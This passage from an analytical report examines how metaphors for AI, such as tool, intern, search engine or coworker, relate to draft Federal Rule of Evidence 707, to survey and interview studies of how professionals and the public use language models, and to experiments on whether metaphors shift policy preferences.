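The committee responded with a new Rule 707, based on the view that doubts about AI's reliability are "akin to" doubts about experts. Machine output offered without an expert must meet the standards for expert testimony if it would count as such testimony coming from a person. In the officer's case, prosecutors would have to show that the picture was clear enough, that the program had done well in tests, and that those tests covered pictures of similar quality. The committee left out Rule 702's requirement that the witness be qualified by training or experience, which a program can't meet in the ordinary sense.

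According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and the objections varied.

**The wording was too broad.** The draft rule covered "machine-generated evidence", and the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) observed that, taken literally, this includes a computer printout. The criticism of the term is fair, but it overstates the rule's reach. The rule applies only to output that would be expert testimony if it came from a human, so it excludes a phone bill, which anyone can read out without expertise.

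**One objection was that the rule was unnecessary or premature.** LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing expert rules already handle sophisticated computer analysis. One witness searched the case law in January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI program's conclusions without an expert, according to testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026). But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both sides may be right, because the witness's finding covers only generative AI, and AI also includes tools such as facial recognition that don't generate text.

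**The rule might let in more bad evidence.** In *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), WLF warned that the rule would "open the door to more unreliable testimony". Critics feared that lawyers would read it as permission to offer AI output without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply is convincing about what the rules permit, but the new rule might still give the idea to lawyers who had never considered it.

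**A machine can't be cross-examined.** An expert who passes Rule 702 still faces cross-examination by the other side's lawyer. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice asked whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. This gap is the most serious weakness in comparing AI evidence to expert testimony, because the judge's check is only the first of two safeguards against a bad expert.

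Bellin prefers to compare AI output to hearsay, an approach his title calls "the Hearsay Solution". The hearsay rule generally excludes statements made outside court, because the other side can't question whoever made them. The committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply to AI, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. But that could also be a reason to exclude the output. If judges treated ChatGPT's conclusion about a defendant as hearsay, they would start from exclusion and look for an exception, while under the expert comparison they ask whether the program is reliable. A well-tested program's output might pass that reliability test and still be excluded as hearsay.

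### The redraft and its prospects

In May 2026 the committee declined to advance Rule 707 and revised it for further study. The new draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. A party would have to give the other side reasonable notice before using such evidence, and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as independent tests.

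The requirement to provide an expert is much stricter than anything in the first draft, and it partly answers the objection about cross-examination. But the committee still compares AI to an expert witness, so the comparison can't explain the change. The committee can use it to decide which standards to borrow, but it leaves open whether a human expert must vouch for the machine. The comparison also appears to have followed from an existing rule, since the committee's stated worry is that parties could evade Rule 702 by offering a program's output without the expert.

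The committee treats acknowledged AI output as expert opinion, but it treats deepfakes, which someone passes off as genuine, as a problem of authenticity under a separate draft, Rule 901(c). The North Carolina State Bar also changed its comparison depending on the task. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey had seen a party challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. That figure is relevant to Rule 901(c), but it doesn't show how often parties offer acknowledged AI output without an expert.

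Rule 707 was still a draft in late 2026. The committee met in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project amid disputes over the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Until one does, a judge who wants to keep a jury from hearing that a chatbot identified the culprit will have to rely on the existing rules.

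## What professionals and the public think a language model is

The comparisons in ethics opinions, patent guidance and court rules may not match how readers, or even the drafters, think of language models. A lawyer can read the D.C. Bar's warning that ChatGPT is not a search engine and still use it as one. To learn what people think, researchers have to ask them or watch them work.

The broadest evidence on the public's views comes from *From tools to thieves*, in which Myra Cheng, Angela Lee and colleagues surveyed 12,933 Americans in monthly rounds between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like ___ because ___", and told participants that accuracy didn't matter. The question was about AI, not language models, so some people had film robots such as the Terminator in mind.

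An open question of this kind can reveal beliefs that a rating scale misses. Suppose two people both rate their trust in AI at 4 out of 5, but one compares it to a calculator and the other to a librarian. The first may blame a wrong answer on a badly worded question, while the second may assume the answer came from a source someone could look up. Similarly, a high trust rating from Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, would not have shown that he thought he was using a "super search engine".

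### Twenty metaphors from the public

The team had 11,790 usable answers. A program grouped answers with similar meanings, which put about 80% of them into 50 groups, and the researchers merged these by hand into 20. They then added any leftover answers that were close enough to one of the 20. About a tenth of the answers still fit nowhere. These are seven of the 20 groups:

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period | From one participant's answer |
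|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change | "the more you put into it the more you get out of it" |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change | "an external brain you can access" |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell | "if google pretended to be a human" |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose | "not always perfect and can be prone to making mistakes" |
| Computer | 7% | Fell | "a computer actively thinking" |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose | "like a professor because it always has the answer" |
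| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change | "It's basically plagiarism" |

No metaphor accounts for much more than a tenth of the answers, so whichever one an organization uses in its guidance, most of its readers would probably have chosen another.

Sorting the answers by topic loses much of what a manager would want to know. One participant compared AI to a maid who needs someone to "oversee them and ensure accuracy". That answer includes a control, but it is in the same "assistant" group as one that only praises AI's fast responses. The researchers put an answer calling humans and AI "different breeds of parrots" under "animal", along with answers about dogs that learn tricks. None of the 20 groups is for text predictors, although at least one participant described AI as a computer that predicts the next word without understanding. The groups therefore can't show how many people hold the view behind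 the "stochastic parrot" metaphor. The answers are public, so another team could recode the "because" half of each one for signs that people expect mistakes or plan to check.

The measure of how human each metaphor seems has a similar weakness. It used a language model to compare how likely "he" or "she" was in the sentence with how likely "it" was. "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so the metaphor counts as human even if the participant only meant that AI explains things.

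By this measure, the share of human metaphors rose by 34% over the period. The metaphors also implied 41% more warmth on average and 8% less competence. Each month's participants were different people, and the share who were white fell from 73.8% in the first round to 62.8% in the last. Nonwhite participants gave more human metaphors, so the changing sample explains some of the rise, but probably not much. Even if they had been 10 percentage points more likely to give one, the change in the sample would have raised the overall share by only about one point.

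Cheng and colleagues' sample is hard to accept as nationally representative, although they describe it that way. People aged 65 or over never made up more than 2.7% of a monthly round, and about two thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The results fit younger, well-educated internet users better than the country as a whole, and data collection ended before AI agents became common at work.

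Men, white participants and people under 38 were more likely than others to compare AI to a search engine. Nonwhite participants more often chose a genie or a god, and older participants more often chose a friend. Nonwhite and older participants also trusted AI more, while women trusted it less than men did. Warning employees that a chatbot is not a search engine corrects a belief that some of them hold, but does little to help those who think of it as an all-knowing friend.

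The abstract says that the metaphors and the perceptions behind them "strongly predict" trust in AI and willingness to adopt it, explaining 21% of the variation in trust and 18% in adoption. But more than half of each figure comes from participants' demographics, how much they used AI and when they took the survey. The choice among the 20 metaphors adds only 3 percentage points for trust and 2 for adoption, so the metaphor alone is a weak predictor of how far a person will trust a chatbot. Scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness add about 6 and 5 more. These scores draw on the whole answer, including the reason, so someone who writes that AI is "there to help you with whatever you need" has already expressed some of the trust that the later questions measure. The survey didn't measure whether people check a chatbot's answers.

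### Developers and their junior colleague

Many software developers think of a model as a junior colleague, much as Mollick did when he called ChatGPT an intern. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about AI and security, then watched 14 of them do a coding task with Google's Gemini. One engineer said he treated AI as a colleague who is "slightly a junior engineer" and trusted it, "but not 100%". Engineers who thought of AI this way were more likely to say they reviewed its suggestions carefully and less likely to say they accepted them wholesale.

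The engineers were less careful in practice than in their descriptions. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed that Gemini's code would let any user change anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it identified a type of attack he hadn't considered. The stakes were low, and one engineer said he wouldn't have been satisfied with the same result at work. Still, someone who read only the interviews would have concluded that the metaphor leads to good checking.

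The engineers may have applied only part of the comparison. They expected to review a junior colleague's work, but a good manager also tells them what the work must achieve. An employer that likes this metaphor could add a rule that every request for code must state its security requirements.

Other studies suggest that developers change metaphors to suit the situation. In *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), developers saw agents as both tools and partners, and leaned toward "tool" or "junior partner" when they knew much more than the agent did. They also knew that agents are bad at learning on the job, something they would expect even a junior developer to do. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025) reports that many developers who work with several agents at once think of them as a team with distinct roles. This metaphor suggests delegating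 a large task by splitting it among specialists, but it doesn't suggest how to check what they produce.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, 2025) reports observations of 13 experienced developers and a survey of 99. The developers enjoyed collaborating with agents but kept control of the software's design, because they cared about its quality and trusted their own judgment of which tasks suited an agent.

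Developers often have practical reasons for not delegating. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% said they worked without an agent when doing the task themselves was faster or easier, 51% when they wanted to understand a problem or practice a skill, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task. These reasons would apply equally to a tool and to a junior colleague.

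### When a team calls a model a tool

The closest evidence of a link between how people describe language models and the controls they choose comes from people who design products. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about times their teams had used, restricted or rejected a language model. Interviewees repeatedly distinguished between tools and teammates, although the interviewers had not brought up the distinction.

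When participants described a model as a tool, a person made the decisions, reviewed the output and was responsible for the result, and their company usually accepted this arrangement. When they described it as a teammate, they were less sure who was responsible, and teams often delayed, restricted or dropped the project. They still welcomed a model as a teammate for brainstorming, where a person would judge the ideas afterward.

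This doesn't show that calling a model a tool leads to better oversight. The participants used "tool" largely to mean a system under clear human control, so the link is partly a matter of definition. Some teams also narrowed a model's task or added a review step to make it more like a tool, so in those cases the control led to the description. One engineer said the breakthrough came from "making the role clearer" rather than improving the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues had only the participants' own accounts of what their teams did, and the engineers who wrote code with Gemini show how far such accounts can differ from practice.

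### A second opinion for doctors

Some trainee doctors reverse the intern comparison and use the model as a substitute for a senior colleague. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany. Fourteen used language models for ideas, such as diagnoses they had not considered, and nine used them to confirm a conclusion they had already reached. One explained that in a hospital "you just call the senior physician", but in a general practice there is nobody to call.

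The trainees typically formed their own view before asking the model, which gives some protection against a confident wrong answer. They most often checked its answers against guidelines and established references, and also relied on their own medical knowledge. But one trainee pointed out that noticing a mistake takes "a certain amount of knowledge", and a doctor who wants reassurance may lack that knowledge. Fourteen said the decision remained theirs, yet three admitted that an answer had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. Telling these doctors to supervise the model as they would an intern would not solve their problem, and a senior colleague they could phone would help more.

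### Choosing tasks instead of metaphors

Studies of lawyers, security staff and journalists show more about which tasks they would give a model than about what they think it is. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people experienced in public defense, the representation of defendants who can't afford a lawyer. They thought AI was most promising for transcribing and summarizing large amounts of evidence. Cost, office restrictions, confidentiality risks and poor quality limited their use of AI.

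*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research. When experienced defenders at one office put 100 questions to Google's NotebookLM, which draws its answers from documents the user supplies, 66% of the answers had problems.

These lawyers seem very different from those in the sanctions cases. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they hadn't known AI could invent things or had taken it for a curated database like Westlaw. Like Schwartz, they had a reason to say this whether or not it was true. Courts also mostly see the lawyers whose checks failed, so the cases can't show how common these beliefs are among lawyers.

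Security staff decide which work to give a language model by how much harm a mistake could do. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people at 17 organizations who monitor computer networks for attacks. Participants rated possible uses of language models by impact and feasibility, then drew a workflow that included a model. Most valued models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analyzing incidents. False alarms are the usual complaint in this job, but the more work participants delegated, the more they worried that everyone would rely on the model and miss attacks. They blamed the models' limits more on their own organizations' lack of preparation and people's overreliance on models than on the models themselves.

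Records of actual use support these accounts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) analyzes 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data and improving their writing, and made the decisions themselves.

*On Controlled Change* (2025) reports a similar division among journalists in the Netherlands. They use AI as a "creative assistant" for ideas and story angles, but call it a tool and not a replacement for their judgment. Because the same people use both "assistant" and "tool", neither word would predict which tasks they hand over.

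### The 76% who see a coworker

*The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a survey that BCG sponsored and ran with MIT Sloan Management Review, with 2,102 respondents in 116 countries. It reports that 76% "view agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool", but does not include the question or the possible answers. If the only choices were "coworker" and "tool", respondents who thought an agent resembled neither still had to pick one.

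Other answers in the same survey give a different impression:

| Respondents' view of AI in their organization | Now | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| It is an assistant | 26% | 61% |
| It is a colleague | 11% | 35% |
| It works independently from humans | 14% | 39% |
| It has decision-making authority | 10% | 35% |

The 76% and 11% figures can both be right because the first is about agentic AI and the second is about AI generally. Only 35% of organizations had started using agentic AI, so many respondents were judging a technology their employer didn't have. The 76% is best understood as an opinion about what agents are like, not as the share of companies that treat them as coworkers. Wiles and colleagues got much lower figures when they asked managers what their own companies do.

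In its press release, Boston Consulting Group (2025) changed "respondents" to "executives". This matters little because the survey was aimed at executives. Leaving out the 11% matters more, because a reader of the headline would think most companies already have AI colleagues.

Ransbotham and colleagues base controls on the coworker comparison. They recommend an "HR for agents" function that would test new agents, review their performance and eventually retire them. But one leader they interviewed described removing the human reviewer only for some low-risk uses. That rule depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so it works whether the agent is seen as a coworker or a tool.

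The survey also covered decision-making authority, so the researchers could test whether the metaphor matters by comparing how much power agents have where respondents see them as coworkers and where they see them as tools. They haven't published that comparison.

### What employers ask their staff

Employers tend to ask staff about their use of generative AI, their worries about it and their training needs. The City of Boston's spring 2025 staff survey covered all three, but the published results don't include what employees think a language model is. Besides inaccuracy and security, more than half of the respondents worried about plagiarism and intellectual property (53.8%) and about data privacy (50.6%), and a third worried about job losses. Most (78%) were interested in learning to use generative AI for work, and employees preferred live training to self-paced courses.

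Two employees may both choose "inaccuracy" for different reasons, which makes the training harder to plan. One may think a chatbot finds outdated web pages, while the other knows it can invent a source. Only the first needs to be taught that chatbots invent sources. The city could identify such employees by asking for the most likely explanation when the assistant cites a report that no one can find. An employee who answers that the report is probably unpublished is making Schwartz's mistake.

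A quarter of Boston's respondents were also less than confident with search engines, so telling them that a chatbot is not a search engine explains one unfamiliar thing in terms of another.

Researchers who study workplaces often ask how people use generative AI and what they think of it. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025) lists 12 interview questions for staff at a national laboratory, about topics such as their tasks, prompts, privacy concerns and hopes. None is about what staff think a model is, though one on "surprising or weird results" comes close, since people are surprised only when they expected something else. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) covers 3,362 public sector workers in the United Kingdom, several other European countries, the United States and South Africa. It breaks down use and opinions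 by profession, and reports that 64% of workers in health care and public health used generative AI, compared with 53% in public safety.

People's mental models of language models are harder to measure than their use of them. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a proposal for a research workshop, points out that the systems are opaque, keep adapting and increasingly act across a user's files and applications. The idea an employee formed of a chatbot last year may not fit the agent that now opens her files.

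### The people who write the policies

No study found so far connects what policy writers think a language model is with the policies they adopt. The interviews covered product designers, who can restrict a model, and the survey covered executives, who can approve a policy, but neither traced a written rule to its author's understanding of language models.

In *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) interviewed the managers responsible for AI at Norway's four largest news organizations before and after the 2025 parliamentary election, along with five journalists. All four managers expected AI to play a major part in the coverage. Three of the organizations planned chatbots to answer voters' questions about politics, but the newsrooms scaled down or shelved most of their plans during early testing.

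Optimism about AI seems to have influenced some rules about using it. The manager at the newspaper VG predicted that AI would "kill the internet" and thought his organization had to explore AI to survive. VG required journalists to run every new idea through an AI service before discussing it with a colleague, and wanted 80% of its journalists to be using AI at the same time.

As their main control, all four newsrooms required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication and to mark any exceptions clearly. Reisjå and Løvlie cite an analysis of newsroom guidelines in 17 countries, almost all of which require human supervision. A rule that common is unlikely to depend on one manager's idea of AI. The managers differed in how many mistakes they would accept. The two public broadcasters, which have legal mandates, were more cautious than the two newspapers, and those mandates explain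 the difference at least as well as the managers' mental models do.

To fill the gap, researchers would have to ask drafters what they think a language model is before drafting starts, keep each version of the policy, and compare organizations that have similar duties and use similar products. If they asked only afterward, drafters might repeat the finished policy's metaphor, which they may have chosen because they thought their staff would understand it.

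## Earlier technologies and experiments: can a description change a policy choice?

Donald Schön, a philosopher who taught urban planning at MIT, argued in 1979 that policymakers pay too much attention to solving problems and too little to how they define them. They define a problem by telling a story about what has gone wrong, and a metaphor in that story can make one remedy seem obvious before anyone has compared the alternatives. Schön called such a metaphor "generative".

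His main example was housing in poor parts of American cities. Planners in the 1950s called such neighborhoods "blighted", as if they had a disease that could spread and return, so they wanted to clear whole areas and rebuild them. Later writers described similar neighborhoods as natural communities whose residents knew and helped each other. On that view, demolition causes the harm, and a city should help people repair their homes and stay.

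Schön illustrated the disease story with *Berman v. Parker*, a Supreme Court decision from 1954. The owners of a department store in Washington, D.C., objected to losing it under a slum clearance plan, because the store was not a slum. The Court ruled against them. It accepted the planners' view that unless they redesigned the whole area, it might decay again "as though possessed of a congenital disease". The metaphor gave the city a reason to take a sound building. But Congress had already made the metaphor a legal category by writing "blighted areas" into the law behind the plan, and the judges thought the choice belonged to Congress.

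Schön worked from documents, but Wanda Orlikowski and Debra Gash went into a large consulting firm and asked people what they thought a new program was for. *Technological Frames* (1994) describes the firm's introduction of Lotus Notes, a program for sharing messages, documents and databases. The firm's technology staff expected it to change how consultants shared their knowledge, while many consultants thought of it as something like e-mail or a spreadsheet, for doing their own work faster. The technology staff concentrated on installing the program and assumed its uses would be obvious, so the training barely covered sharing. Consultants mostly used Notes for their own work, if they used it at all.

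The two groups' technological frames were only part of the cause. In an earlier paper on the same firm, Orlikowski reported that consultants had little time to learn a new program because they had to bill their hours to clients, and that they competed with each other for promotion. A consultant who saw Notes as the technology staff did would still have had good reasons to keep her best ideas to herself. A company whose staff ignore a rule about chatbots should check whether deadlines contribute to the problem, as well as how staff describe the chatbots.

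### Cyberspace as a place

Courts faced a similar choice of descriptions when companies first asked them to keep people away from computers connected to the internet. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge, a website that compared auctions, was using software to search eBay's pages about 100,000 times a day. eBay sued for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property. The federal judge compared eBay to an auction house with limited seating, which could turn away visitors who did not intend to bid, and he ordered Bidder's Edge to stop the searches.

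Three years later, the California Supreme Court decided *Intel v. Hamidi* the other way, by four votes to three. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six rounds of critical e-mails to thousands of the company's staff. Intel's supporters wanted the court to treat the company's servers like land, from which an owner can exclude even people who do no damage. The majority instead compared the computers to telephones and fax machines. It ruled that Hamidi had not committed trespass because he had not damaged the computers or slowed them down.

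The comparison and the result changed together, which makes this grade 3 evidence. The facts also differed, since the searches used some of eBay's capacity and Hamidi's e-mails had no noticeable effect on Intel's. A judge who never thought of cyberspace as a place could have reached both results by asking whether the equipment had been harmed or was likely to be. The place metaphor mattered most to Intel's attempt to win a right to exclude people without showing any harm. The law professor Mark Lemley objected at the time that nobody is really "in" cyberspace, since people only send data between computers.

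A metaphor can also shape institutions. In a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas notes that the US military long treated cyberspace as another domain of war, like land, sea, air and space. He credits this description with expanding the military's role in cyber security and supporting the creation of US Cyber Command. It is hard to know how much the metaphor contributed, because growing attacks on computer networks would have given the military a reason to act anyway.

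### Five stages and 55 analogies

Maas distinguishes five stages at which a metaphor can affect what happens to a technology:

| Stage | One of Maas's examples |
|---|---|
| Inventing and investing | Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors canceled its EV1 |
| Studying the effects | An analogy between software code and legal texts drew legal scholars into studying code |
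| Setting the agenda | Vivid accounts of injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, but did less for the one against "killer robots" |
| Making policy | Early debates about nanotechnology drew on analogies with asbestos and genetically modified organisms |
| Writing and applying law | Plaintiffs suing the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools, while critics of that analogy preferred an inspector who measures works of art |

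Organizations write rules for their staff mostly in the last two stages. By then, a metaphor from an earlier stage may already have influenced which problems the drafters know about. For example, a committee that has heard only about invented citations will probably write a rule about citations.

Maas sorts his 55 analogies for AI by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what effects it has. The list can help a drafter find other comparisons for a chatbot, but it can't show how often officials use each one or whether anyone chose a different rule because of it. The policy implications listed with each analogy are Maas's account of what it emphasizes, and some could support opposing policies. "Black box", for example, draws attention to a lack of accountability, but may also hide the human decisions behind a system, so either a strict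 policy or a lax one could seem to confirm the metaphor's influence.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments that vary only the metaphor concern crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about a fictional city called Addison, where murders had risen from 330 to more than 500 in three years. Half the students read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking" in every neighborhood. The others read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighborhood. All of them then wrote what Addison should do.

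The researchers had first asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Everyone wanted to catch the beast and cage or kill it, and to find the source of the virus and stop it from spreading. The researchers therefore predicted that "beast" would lead students to propose more police and prisons, and "virus" to propose social reforms such as better schools. Two coders sorted the students' answers without knowing which version each had read.

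Four more experiments, with participants recruited online, changed how and where the metaphor appeared:

| Experiment | Where people met the metaphor | Favored enforcement after "beast" | Favored enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several words in two sentences | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | One word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | A separate vocabulary question before the report | 64% | 65% |
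| 4 | One word in the first sentence | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | One word in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

In the last two experiments, people chose which subject to investigate further instead of proposing a remedy. The metaphor affected their choices when it came at the start of the report but not at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky argue that an early metaphor affects how people understand vague phrases later in the text, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In the third experiment, the words "beast" and "virus" had no effect when they were unrelated to crime.

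Most students in the first experiment favored enforcement whichever version they read, so the metaphor changed the size of the majority but not the winning policy. Only 3% named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics. Many of them may have been right, since an 18-point difference could arise without the metaphor changing most people's answers. But if some people are influenced without noticing, asking committee members whether a metaphor swayed them won't reliably show whether it did.

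### A disputed replication

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments. They retested Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), a follow-up in which people chose from a list of five policies. Steen and colleagues added a version that called crime a "problem", and in two experiments they asked for people's preferences before and after reading.

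Their largest experiment had 1,026 participants, enough to detect a small effect. It scored people from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two policies involved enforcement. The averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Reading about rising crime did increase people's preference for enforcement, whichever word the text used. In the Dutch experiment, the average rose from 1.16 before the report to 1.44 after it.

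*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) replied that people had come to see one of the five policies differently. In 2011 people rated neighborhood watch programs 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but in 2014 a new group rated them 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own and looked only at each person's first choice. When they counted neighborhood watch as reform, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers chose enforcement. Under the old classification, the "virus" readers had seemed to favor enforcement more.

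The new ratings are a good reason to reclassify the answer, but an effect that changes direction when one answer is reclassified is fragile. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran a cleaner test, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of people who read the "beast" metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the "virus" metaphor. The published result is statistically significant, but the test was of whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. The direct difference between the two percentages is 7.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 16.

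In 2011 the researchers had reported that the metaphor made a bigger difference than political party. But in the two-choice experiment, Republicans and Democrats were 22 points apart, nearly three times the difference between the metaphors.

A German replication with 115 participants was inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, call it a success because participants who read the "beast" metaphor proposed more enforcement. But they used a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction and is easier to pass. They also left out answers that gave equal weight to reform and enforcement, about a quarter of the total. With those answers included, as in the original method, the difference was not significant.

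Pooled results from many studies also suggest a small effect. In *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, Sopory and Dillard (2002) found an average correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and changing attitudes. If opinion is evenly split, that corresponds to about 53.5% support with the metaphor and 46.5% without it. The correlation was highest, at 0.42, when a text used a single new metaphor early on for a familiar subject. In *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) combined 91 results on political messages, from 34,783 participants, and also found that metaphors were more persuasive than literal language. The effect was larger when the metaphor shaped the whole argument, as when a news story treats an election as a race, than when it appeared only in particular words.

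These averages combine very different results. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) describes the effects found in meta-analyses as small and varied, and notes that some metaphors have made a text less persuasive. In the paper's own experiments, people read an opinion piece calling for United Nations troops in an invented war. New metaphors made a longer version of the piece seem clearer and better written, which in turn made readers somewhat more favorable to the policy. They did not have this effect in a shorter version. Part of a metaphor's influence may therefore come from making the text seem better written, regardless of what the comparison implies about the subject.

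Most of the pooled studies also compare a metaphor with plain language. A committee choosing between "intern" and "search engine" needs to know how much the effects of two metaphors differ, and the crime experiments are closer to that comparison.

### Describing AI

Experiments on AI have measured beliefs, opinions about policy and behavior, and a description that affects one of these may leave the others unchanged.

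The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises advocates on communication, ran the largest set of experiments but published results only for beliefs. It surveyed 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023 and describes the work in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Most participants read one of 32 short messages, while control groups read nothing. Some messages used a metaphor, such as AI "echoing" or "amplifying" society's biases, while others gave a plain explanation.

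The amplification metaphor lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4% compared with the control group, and raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by a similar amount. The echo metaphor raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by less than 2%. A second echo message, which added that AI reflects the interests of powerful people, raised it by 6.5%. Since both messages used the echo metaphor, the argument about power probably had a larger effect than the metaphor. Participants also read in both messages that AI causes "real harm" shortly before answering whether it does.

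Plain explanations worked about as well. Agreement that AI doesn't need humans fell by 4% to 6% when messages described the people who choose the data, design the programs and interpret the results. In an earlier pilot with 250 people, any of five definitions of AI as a way to find patterns in data improved understanding. An organization may not need a metaphor to teach its staff how a chatbot works.

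FrameWorks also asked whether people supported particular policies, such as independent audits of training data and a rule that companies must get permission before training on personal data. Those answers would have been the most relevant to controls, but the published charts cover only beliefs. The charts present findings that support FrameWorks' recommendations, selected from many combinations of messages and questions, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

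*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* measured opinions about policy in a national survey that asked about developing, funding and banning AI. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as Pandora's box. Pictures of friendly or menacing machines had no effect by themselves. The result is believable but is weak evidence about the effect of metaphors, because one description was favorable and the other was a warning. Two neutral comparisons, such as to a calculator and to a spreadsheet, would probably produce a smaller difference in support.

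The best evidence on real policymakers comes from an experiment that tested stories rather than metaphors. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff of Purdue University worked with a think tank to e-mail all of the roughly 7,300 U.S. state legislators. Some got a story, such as one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only basic facts about the think tank. Every e-mail invited the legislators to a webinar.

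The stories increased engagement by 30% over the control group, about as much as the expert information did. Engagement meant clicking on the material, or registering for or attending the webinar. The 30% is relative, so if 10 in 100 legislators in the control group had engaged, 13 in 100 would have engaged with a story. Messages about ethics worked as well as messages about economic competition. The experiment measured what legislators actually did, but a legislator who clicks on a story about a wrongful arrest may still vote against regulating facial recognition.

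*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), by Pranav Khadpe and colleagues, tested how descriptions of a chatbot affect people's judgment of it after they use it. The 260 participants thought they were using an AI assistant, but human operators wrote the replies without knowing how the researchers had described the assistant to each person. Some descriptions suggested little competence, such as a toddler, and others suggested a lot, such as a trained professional. People who expected less rated the assistant more highly and were more willing to use it again. But when people who had not yet used an assistant were asked which they would like to try, they preferred the ones that sounded competent.

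The metaphor had opposite effects before and after use because people compared the assistant with what they had expected. Mollick's description of ChatGPT as an intern who lies may have helped its reputation by lowering expectations. But a pleasantly surprised user may check the output less, so these effects don't show that modest metaphors make people check more carefully. The ALEX-3 experiment measured checking and found that calling an AI tool an employee had almost no average effect on it.

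### From one reader to a committee

A reasonable guess is that people's policy preferences would differ by 5 to 8 percentage points between two contrasting metaphors in a short text, though the true difference could be zero. The 18-point difference reported in 2011 is probably too high, given the later results. Thibodeau and Boroditsky argue that a metaphor might have more influence outside the laboratory, where people repeat and extend it. That may be true, but people there also hear competing metaphors.

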